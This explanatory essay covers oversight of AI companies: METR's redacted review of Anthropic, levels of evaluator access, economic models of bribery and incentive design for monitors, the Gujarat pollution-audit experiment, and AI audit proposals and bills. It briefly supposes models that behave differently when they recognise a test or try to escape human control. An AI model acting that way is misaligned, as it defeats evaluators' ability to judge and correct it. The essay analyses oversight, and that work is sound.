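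Readers can check METR's conclusion about the rate of progress more easily than its conclusion about the cause. They have the benchmark analysis for the rate, although the scores come from Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. The redaction matters because of Anthropic's own safety policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the earlier rate, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from other inputs such as computing power. The redactions most affect the evidence for the second condition.

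Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Outsiders can still test whether a redacted finding is consistent with what else they know. Cotra reasons that researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress, so AI would have to speed up the researchers far more than twofold, by her rough estimate tenfold, to double the overall pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The two numbers are consistent, but Cotra calls hers very uncertain, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and both numbers ultimately depend on information from Anthropic.

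Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so it may not amount to proof. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then examine the evidence directly, but the public would still have to rely on other people's accounts of it.

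Redaction creates a further problem even if the evaluator is fully reliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while verdicts rest on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not usually make claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute. A sealed verdict in a mature field can at least refer to a known method, but in AI safety the method is among the things other researchers need to debate.

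### What deeper access changes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives outsiders access. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It has therefore begun to give METR "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Other reviews have had far less access, and a monitor's access determines which statements it can check.

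| What the monitor can examine | What it can check | What it still takes from the company |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | How the model answers the monitor's questions | How the company trained it, and what else it has built |
| The company's internal report | Whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Logs, internal data and staff | Whether different records and accounts agree | Whether the important records are among them |
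| The model's weights | What happens inside the model, and whether results repeat exactly | Whether customers get the same model |

A monitor can find serious faults just by reading a report. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR could judge this without knowing whether the conclusion was true.

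The terms of publication also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, Dye's problem recurs where a company holds a veto, because the public cannot tell a suppressed review from one that nobody wrote.

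Logs and interviews make deception harder because a false record has to agree with other records and with what people remember. They also reveal disagreements that a company's summary can leave out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI, so METR could not have got a definite answer to that question even if everyone had been completely candid.

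A monitor that holds a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, can examine the model's internal activity, alter it to see what changes, and repeat a test offline under identical conditions. These checks are useful if the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Trask and colleagues note that few outside evaluators obtain the weights of leading models, because the weights are valuable and potentially dangerous if they leak. Evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret. If they test a model over the company's ordinary connection, the company receives the questions in plain text, and they could end up in the next model's training data.

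At every level of access, the monitor has to ask whether it has seen everything that matters, and sometimes it can do little more than ask the company. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR gave the company a list of questions about circumstances that could make the test results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in the results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such a list does not verify anything by itself, but a company that is asked directly can no longer omit a fact innocently, and it may hesitate to deny in writing an awkward fact it would willingly have left out.

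A monitor on the premises can also report what it was not shown. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and Bot Mutiny lists the cancelled check among METR's disclosures. The public therefore knows that METR has not verified the division, although the division itself is still unknown to them.

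## Can incentives end the chain without an honest observer?

Deeper access gives a monitor more to report, but the public still has to believe the report. To avoid relying on the monitor's honesty, economists have assumed that it is lazy and would take a bribe, and asked whether payments and penalties could still make it look carefully and report what it sees.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a company gains 1 by breaking a safety rule, in some unit of money, and loses 9 if an inspector reports it. The inspector visits with probability p, and for now she is honest and never misses a violation. The company's expected gain from breaking the rule is

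(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is zero at p = 10%. If a visit is at least that likely, a company that cares only about money has no reason to break the rule, and nobody has to judge its character.

Now suppose the inspector is for sale. Her report would turn the company's gain of 1 into a loss of 9, so the company would pay up to 10 to suppress it. If she risks a penalty of 100 for taking the money, a supervisor has to re-examine at least 10% of her visits, because 10% of 100 is 10. But then the supervisor has something to sell too. An inspector he has caught would pay up to 100 for his silence, leaving aside anything the company might add. The same question returns at each level:

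| Monitor | Visits per 100 sites | Largest bribe on offer | Penalty needed if someone re-examines 10% of the visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Supervisor's superior | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Next superior | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The number of visits falls quickly from one level of checking to the next, so even an endless chain of this kind would need only about 11.1 visits per hundred sites, hardly more than the first level alone.

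The penalties are hard to enforce because they grow tenfold at each level and people have only so much to lose. If the unit is $1 million, the inspector's penalty has to be $100 million. An inspector whose savings and future earnings come to $2 million would take a $10 million bribe even if she were certain that the supervisor would find out. Sending several inspectors who work separately helps, since the company has to bribe all of them. With ten inspectors, it could offer each only $1 million on average, and a 50% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter them. Higher pay also helps. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that well-paid enforcers take fewer bribes as long as someone supervises them.

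A corrupt inspector can still deter violations if the bribe she demands is large enough. Suppose a company gains 1 by breaking a rule and must pay her 5 to stay silent if she inspects it. If the probability of inspection is p, the company's expected gain is 1 − 5p, so inspections deter it when p is at least 20%. If the bribe is only 2, p must be at least 50%. Deterrence is weakest when bribes are small, and the last person in the chain can accept a small one because nobody is there to penalise him. The person below him then has little to fear and can also accept a small bribe, and so on down to the company. The economists' answers therefore mostly concern the last person in the chain.

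### Making the last monitor care

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who will monitor the monitor in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), a paper about why firms have owners. When two men lift heavy cargo onto a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each worked, so each is tempted to leave the lifting to the other. A third person can specialise in watching them. To stop him from slacking in turn, Alchian and Demsetz give him whatever remains of the team's earnings after everyone else is paid, so he loses money if he overlooks slacking.

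Incentives end the chain only where the monitor suffers from what it misses. The owners of an AI company receive its profit, which makes safety violations tempting, while much of the harm would fall on other people. To give a monitor the same stake in safety that owners have in profit, someone would have to make it pay for the harm, as an insurer does, but no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

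Hurwicz discusses the regress near the end of his Nobel lecture, where he remarks that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". He thinks enforcement often works anyway, and gives several reasons.

Some enforcement is physical and doesn't depend on a guard staying honest. Devices in car parks slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington state used to punish offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat. Someone still has to build the device or take the offender to the island. Hurwicz considers physical enforcement perhaps the least important of his answers.

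Hurwicz gives more weight to people he calls *intervenors*, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or standing to discourage it in the guardians below them. He has certain judges in mind and thinks such people exist, though they may be rare. This answer again relies on an honest observer at the top of the chain. Glaucon found it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, and Hurwicz reads him as assuming that all guardians are intervenors.

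Hurwicz's other answers rely on self-interest. If the guards and their supervisors are both corrupt but the supervisors hold elected office, voters can throw them out. The voters are then third-level guardians, and since the first-level guards are meant to protect the voters, the chain forms a loop. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, ended this with a sting operation. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe they acted out of self-interest.

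Both cases depend on the person at the top gaining more from exposing corruption than from joining it. Voters also need someone to tell them about the corruption. Hurwicz concludes only that enforcement is "not always impossible", and cites Prohibition in the United States as a law that nobody managed to enforce. He says his simplest arrangement, in which three guards watch each other in a circle, works only if watching makes people truthful.

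### Paying for a report that matches a secret

Suppose a regulator pays an inspector for each violation she reports. If her inspections deter companies, she will find nothing, earn nothing, and have no reason to keep looking. Once the companies notice that she has stopped, they can go back to breaking the rules. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that avoids this by ensuring there is always something to find. The contract is meant for the hardest case, where only the monitor sees what happened and looking takes effort.

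The working version of the paper, Rahman (2009), begins with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her if the money does not match the bills. On some nights Ann secretly takes money out and pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On the other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob does not know which kind of night it is, so he can be sure of his wage only if he counts the money and tells the truth.

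The same idea works for a monitor who watches a worker:

1. The principal, who wants the work done, secretly tells the worker each day either to work or to slack, choosing at random.
2. The monitor looks, or doesn't bother, and reports "working" or "slacking".
3. The principal compares the report with the secret instruction and pays the monitor only if they match.

Suppose the principal orders slacking on 10% of days and looking costs the monitor 1. A matching report earns w. A monitor who looks always reports correctly and keeps w − 1. One who stays in bed and always reports "working" is right on 90% of days and earns 0.9w. Looking is worthwhile only if

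w − 1 ≥ 0.9w, which means w ≥ 10

The principal would have to pay 10 a day for an effort that costs 1. Rahman's contract is cheaper because it pays more for the rarer match. If the principal orders work with probability μ, a correct report of "working" earns 1/μ and a correct report of "slacking" earns 1/(1 − μ). If the principal orders slacking on 10% of days, these payments are about 1.11 and 10. A monitor who looks receives 2 on average and keeps 1 after the cost of his effort. If he doesn't look, he also earns 1 on average, whatever he reports. He is therefore indifferent, and a slightly higher payment makes him look.

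The worker also needs a reason to obey. Rahman calls the monitor Robinson and the worker Friday, and working costs Friday 1. The principal asks Robinson to monitor on randomly chosen days, say one in five, without telling Friday which. On those days, the principal pays Friday 5 if he was told to work and Robinson reports that he did. If Friday works whenever he is told to, he earns an average of 1 for each day he works, which covers his effort. The principal can then make both monitoring and ordered slacking very rare, so that on nearly every day Friday works and Robinson rests. The loss of output shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

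Rahman gives a general argument for why this ends the regress, so that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". Suppose the monitor departs from his instructions. If the departure changes the pattern of reports in any circumstances, the principal can set payments that make it unprofitable. If it never changes the reports, the monitor's new behaviour exposes everyone else's misconduct just as well, so he is still doing his job. The monitor might then depart from the new behaviour, and so on, but Rahman proves that under standard conditions, such as a finite number of possible actions, at least one way of behaving has no departure that is both profitable and undetectable.

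### What the secret contract takes for granted

The contract removes the need to trust the monitor's honesty, but not the principal's. Rahman assumes that a disinterested mediator or machine gives the instructions confidentially and that someone enforces the payments. Without these conditions, the contract can fail.

If the instructions leak, the monitor can submit the right report without checking. The worker is the most likely source of a leak. Suppose Friday tells Robinson his instructions every morning. Robinson can then report accordingly and collect every payment without monitoring, and Friday can slack on days when he should work and still receive his 5. Rahman extends his model to deviations by groups in the 2009 version, but the simple contract does not prevent this collusion.

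The choice of days must also be random. If Ann takes money only on Mondays, Bob can skip counting for the rest of the week.

The principal also has an incentive to break its promise to pay. On a day when it orders slacking, it owes the monitor 10 for a correct report and could avoid paying by claiming to have ordered work. This incentive grows as orders to slack become rarer. If the principal orders slacking on 1% of days, the monitor's average pay is still 2, but a correct report of slacking earns 100. Rahman assumes that the instructions are verifiable, so in practice the principal would need to record them in a form that neither side can alter afterwards.

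Hurwicz makes a similar point about economic models in general. He argues that an arrangement does not enforce itself just because it is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. Some economists conclude that it does, but the models include only the strategies that the rules permit. A player may still gain by cheating, and somebody has to make sure that the outcomes the rules specify follow.

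Over a longer relationship, some rewards are impossible without a binding promise. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh 2026) models an immigration authority that can check whether a visa officer really studied an application. Each check that confirms the officer's diligence lets the authority check less in future. It can reduce checks further by promising that an officer with a good enough record will eventually be allowed to slack permanently, because he then has more to lose if he is caught slacking before that. But an authority that can't bind itself won't keep this promise, because it would rather dismiss an officer who no longer works. The officer can foresee this, so the promise gives him no incentive to work.

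Some institutions already use secret tests of this kind. Rahman mentions covert tests of American airport screeners, and young people whom police send into bars to check whether staff ask for identification. In both cases, the testers work for the principal and have no reason to warn the monitor. In an AI audit, a regulator could slip invented records of dangerous answers into the files and pay the auditor for each one it reports. Like other planted violations, these would catch careless auditors more reliably than bribed ones. A company that pays an auditor to overlook a real failure can tell it which failure is real, and the auditor can then report all the invented ones and be paid by both the regulator and the company.

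### Outbidding the bribe

Jean Tirole brought this kind of side deal into the economics of organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence, which he can hide but not forge, and the agent may pay him to hide it. The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the agent would pay him to hide it. In the inspection example, a reward of 10 for each proven violation would match the company's best offer, and the regulator would not need to catch the inspector taking bribes.

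The condition about forgery matters because, if the inspector can invent evidence, a reward of 10 gives her a reason to accuse innocent companies or to demand money for not accusing them. The regulator would then have to check her accusations, which brings back the need for a supervisor.

In Tirole's model, the agent bribes the supervisor after the supervisor finds evidence. The agent could also bribe the supervisor beforehand not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. When looking is slow and expensive, as it is in much AI testing, a bribe not to look is a more serious worry, and it leaves no suppressed evidence to discover later.

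Ortner and Chassang (2017) show that a principal can also make bribery harder by varying the inspector's incentives at random and keeping them secret, so that the company doesn't know how large a bribe she would accept. Suppose lying would cost half of all inspectors nothing and the other half 6, on average, and that the company can make only one offer. A bribe of just over 6 always works and saves the company almost 4 of the 10 at stake, while a token bribe works half the time and saves it 5 on average. The company therefore offers the token bribe, and half of the inspectors report it. If it had known what each inspector stood to lose, it would have bribed them all. They caution that random incentives are not always best, because this depends on what the two sides already know about each other. Like Rahman's contract, the method works only if the principal can keep a secret.

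### Paying for agreement

All of these schemes need someone who sometimes knows the truth, such as a supervisor who re-examines the site or a principal who gave the secret order. *Peer prediction* tries to do without such a person by paying people according to how their reports compare with those of others who saw the same thing. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes it as a way to get self-interested people to reveal private information that nobody can verify.

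Suppose two laboratories test an AI model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A test costs a laboratory 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and each laboratory receives 10 if their reports agree. If both test and report truthfully, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and each earns 7.2 on average after paying for the test. If one skips the test while the other remains honest, they agree only half the time, and the one that skipped earns 5 on average. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium. But if both always write "pass", they agree every time and earn 10 each without testing.

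Such schemes have many of these uninformative equilibria. Kong and colleagues note that in the original form of peer prediction, telling the truth is typically not the equilibrium that pays best. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that in any market of the kind it studies, where later predictions settle the earlier ones, it is an equilibrium for everyone to make the same meaningless report.

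Groups can also slide into a meaningless consensus without agreeing to cheat. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses people who see a fine-grained signal, such as the quality of an essay, but can report only "high" or "low". Each person picks a cut-off and is paid for agreeing with others. If most reports are "high", reporting "high" on a borderline case is more likely to produce a match, so everyone lowers their cut-off a little. That makes "high" more common, and the process tends to continue until the reports mean nothing. Some patterns of signals have a stable intermediate cut-off, but the meaningless consensus is usually stable as well.

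Better payment rules help up to a point. For reports with two possible values, Kong and colleagues show that a slight modification can, in general, make truth-telling pay more than any other equilibrium, but the designer has to know how likely the different signals are. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) addresses the case where the designer doesn't know this. It proves that, for a large class of schemes, truth-telling can never pay strictly more than certain arrangements in which everyone swaps the labels, for example by writing "pass" for "fail" and vice versa. It also gives a scheme in which truth-telling does as well as any such swap and better than every other symmetric equilibrium.

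*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares two ways of using occasional access to the truth. One pays people only according to spot checks against the truth, and the other adds peer prediction, which compares people's reports with one another. The paper proves that adding peer prediction requires more spot checks for every scheme in a broad class, assuming that people have more than one signal they could agree on.

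The example of the two laboratories shows why. Suppose someone spot-checks some of the models to establish whether they are safe, and pays each laboratory 25 if its report was right. A laboratory that tests is right 90% of the time, and one that always writes "pass" is right 50% of the time. Testing therefore raises the expected reward by 10 for each model that is spot-checked, so checking 10% of models is enough to cover the testing cost of 1. Suppose the laboratories also receive the payment of 10 for agreement on all the other models, and both have fallen into always writing "pass". A laboratory that starts to test honestly will disagree with its counterpart half the time and lose those payments. Spot checks then have to include 40% of models before honest testing is worth it.

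Payment for agreement also spoils agreement as evidence, because it gives the laboratories a reason not to work independently.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a combination of such incentives on real auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays its auditor, as AI companies generally do.

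Everyone the researchers spoke to considered the audit reports unreliable, even though the system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples properly, and some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

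The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
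- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* took place, but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings came to the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

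Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors or the regulator, so that the two systems could be compared directly.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
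| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, while 59% of back-check readings were above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster under the limit shows that some continued.

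Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. So the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. This is the study's strongest evidence that incentives can produce truthful reports from people who otherwise falsify them.

The reformed plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average effect is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped.

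Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately and introduced them all together. They also argue that some changes would do little alone. For instance, a higher fee without back-checks would only pay auditors more for the same false report. Weaker evidence suggests that checking and pay both mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

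### Who was trusted in Gujarat

The design relied on the engineering colleges instead of on the auditors' honesty. It treated the colleges' readings as the truth when judging each auditor's accuracy and setting its pay. Mostly the same institutions carried out the final pollution survey, so the main results also depend on them.

There are reasons to think the colleges measured honestly. They were licensed for a different class of plant, so they had no future clients to please among the plants they checked. Their readings didn't bunch under the legal limit, and at plants under the old system, more than 40% of their readings showed a violation. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Repeating a fifth of the back-checks could guard against this and would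 cover only 4% of the original readings, but whoever repeated them would become the new last monitor.

The researchers were also part of the trusted base. They made the random assignments and raised the money for the central fund, and they wanted accurate readings because they were running a study. A permanent scheme would need a public body to do the same work, and plants would have a strong incentive to lobby that body for a lenient auditor.

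Finally, the plants cleaned up only because they expected the regulator to act on an accurate report. The regulator's records show that it usually reserved closure warnings and disconnection from water or electricity for extreme cases. Plants less than 50% over the limit faced these measures less than 10% of the time, while plants at more than ten times the limit faced them more than 70% of the time. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, which fits the finding that their pollution did not change on average.

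## How do proposals for auditing AI companies answer the question?

Most proposals for auditing AI companies borrow from US financial auditing. There, an audit firm checks a company's accounts, a public board checks the audit firm, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees the board. Congress created the board in 2002, after a leading audit firm approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

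### Enron and the board that followed

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, the year before it went bankrupt, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

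Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The example doesn't quite fit, because Enron supplied less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen. The partners in Andersen's Houston office depended heavily on Enron, but a limit on one client's share of the whole firm's revenue would not have caught that dependence.

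At the time, the large audit firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and passed it at about the time Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this circle with a layer above the firms and changed several incentives:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. A levy, paid mainly by public companies, funds it.
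- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts it will examine.
- Chief executives and finance directors certify the accounts personally and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones.

The new layer has also had problems. Some of the board's staff moved to KPMG, another large audit firm, and KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect, so it could review those files in advance. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating in training exams. Like Rahman's contract for the monitor, the inspections depended on a secret, which employees took with them when they changed jobs.

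There are no more auditors above the SEC. The president appoints its commissioners, Congress can change its powers, and the courts can overrule it. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board but struck down the rule that made its members hard to remove, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. The president, Congress and the courts don't routinely re-examine accounts. A court acts when someone brings a case, and it can then compel testimony and send people to prison.

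So the chain of checkers ends with institutions whose honesty nobody has certified, but which people can challenge in public through appeals and elections. The last checkers are Hurwicz's voters. This is a reasonable place to stop, but these institutions act slowly. Enron's shareholders lost their money long before its executives went to prison, and if an AI model helped someone cause an epidemic, a conviction years later would be of little use.

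### What an AI auditor can check

Auditors can check many financial claims against records kept outside the company. For example, they can ask a bank how much cash a customer holds there. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion listed in its accounts as held at two Philippine banks turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved earlier accounts, reportedly after relying on documents from Wirecard and a trustee when it could have asked a bank directly. Auditors of AI companies usually can't make this kind of check, because no outsider keeps a matching record of how a model behaved in the company's tests.

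Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes further differences between financial audits and AI audits. (Fathom sponsored a California law on AI auditors, discussed below.) A financial auditor examines a fixed set of books at one date, while developers keep changing AI systems, which can also give different answers to the same question. Accountants also share rules for what counts as correct. AI evaluators lack such rules, so a client may help write its own test. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help the client define what "good" means in every engagement.

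AI claims are easier to check than financial accounts in one respect, because an auditor with access to the same model can repeat its safety tests as often as it likes, while nobody can rerun a company's trading year. The hardest claims to check are those about what the company did, such as whether it secretly trained other models, and claims that a system is safe in general.

### Four levels of assurance

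The fullest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they may have an interest in more demand for such work. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a process in which independent outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Under the proposal, an audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

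Proposals for auditing AI companies call for auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a model passes its tests. The company may also run a riskier model internally, or relax a filter the week after the audit. It may connect the model to tools that make it dangerous, or store its weights where a thief can copy them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for the mistakes people make when they judge a whole company by one part.

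No audit can rule out everything, so they define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in what the auditor examines and in what it still assumes:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can catch | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | The company's statements are largely true |
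| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, records and staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
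| 4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, surprise inspections, several separately chosen teams | Deliberate deception, even relatively small hidden training runs | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR's later investigation of Anthropic's rate of progress does not fit the scale neatly, because it examined internal records in detail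 but did not test the unreleased models.

The last column of the table in effect lists trusted bases. It includes the company's honesty at level 2 but not at level 3, where the auditor's honesty first appears. But the lower levels also depend on the auditor, arguably more heavily, because a single organisation may do all the work at level 1. Brundage and colleagues don't list this dependence among the assumptions there.

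A company that wants to deceive its auditor will mostly do it by leaving things out. At the higher levels, auditors would therefore use *compute accounting*, which means tracking how the company used its computing power. If the records account for only 80% of it, the company may have used the rest to train a model it didn't mention. Auditors would also check random samples of the logs and compare public documents with private ones. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. But Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high. Level 4 is for such cases, including a possible agreement between the United States and China, and depends partly on special hardware.

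Assuming that "at least one auditor is honest and competent" is much weaker than assuming that all of them are. But one honest auditor helps only if others learn what it found. If a lead auditor writes the conclusion and leaves out a subcontractor's objection, the subcontractor is in the same position as Carl Bass. The proposal partly deals with this by having an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audit.

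That body would be an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that accredits auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. One way to test an auditor would be to have another auditor repeat its work with the same access, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

### Public bodies, assigned firms and licensed firms

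An oversight body of this kind leaves the audits to private firms. In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine existing audit regimes, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, to work out which audits a government should do itself. They distinguish auditors by who selects them:

- Public bodies face public scrutiny and can obtain security clearances, but they are slow to expand or change direction.
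- Private auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work, because the public body decides whether to use them again.
- Private auditors chosen by the company are quick and flexible, but have a reason to be lenient if they want to be chosen again.
- Internal auditors have the best access and the least independence.

Stein and colleagues compared how regimes divide auditing between government bodies and private firms. Government bodies tended to do more of it where the possible harm was greater and the information more sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit governance and security, and test models from the outside, under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for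 the public share of this work. Stein and colleagues say their comparison does not directly measure how well the regimes perform.

Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditing. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. Having a public body assign private auditors would keep some advantages of both public and private auditing. In Gujarat, assigning auditors was one of several changes that together made audits more truthful, though nobody knows how much it contributed.

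Lawmakers have shown more interest in licences, which let a public body vouch for private auditors without choosing one for each company. Recent American bills call the licensed firms *independent verification organisations*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with text dated 22 July, would have an under secretary in the Department of Commerce license them. Applicants would have to submit their test methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The licensed organisations would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

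Under the bill, an organisation could lose its licence for several reasons, including a misleading plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. The verifier would thus suffer for what it misses, as Alchian and Demsetz thought a monitor should. But disasters are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years. A cautious one might list every conceivable defect to protect itself, which would make its reports less informative.

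An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), took a similar approach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a federal centre for AI standards would certify the verifiers, and that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a verifier that found non-compliance or an imminent threat would notify the federal attorney general and those of participating states.

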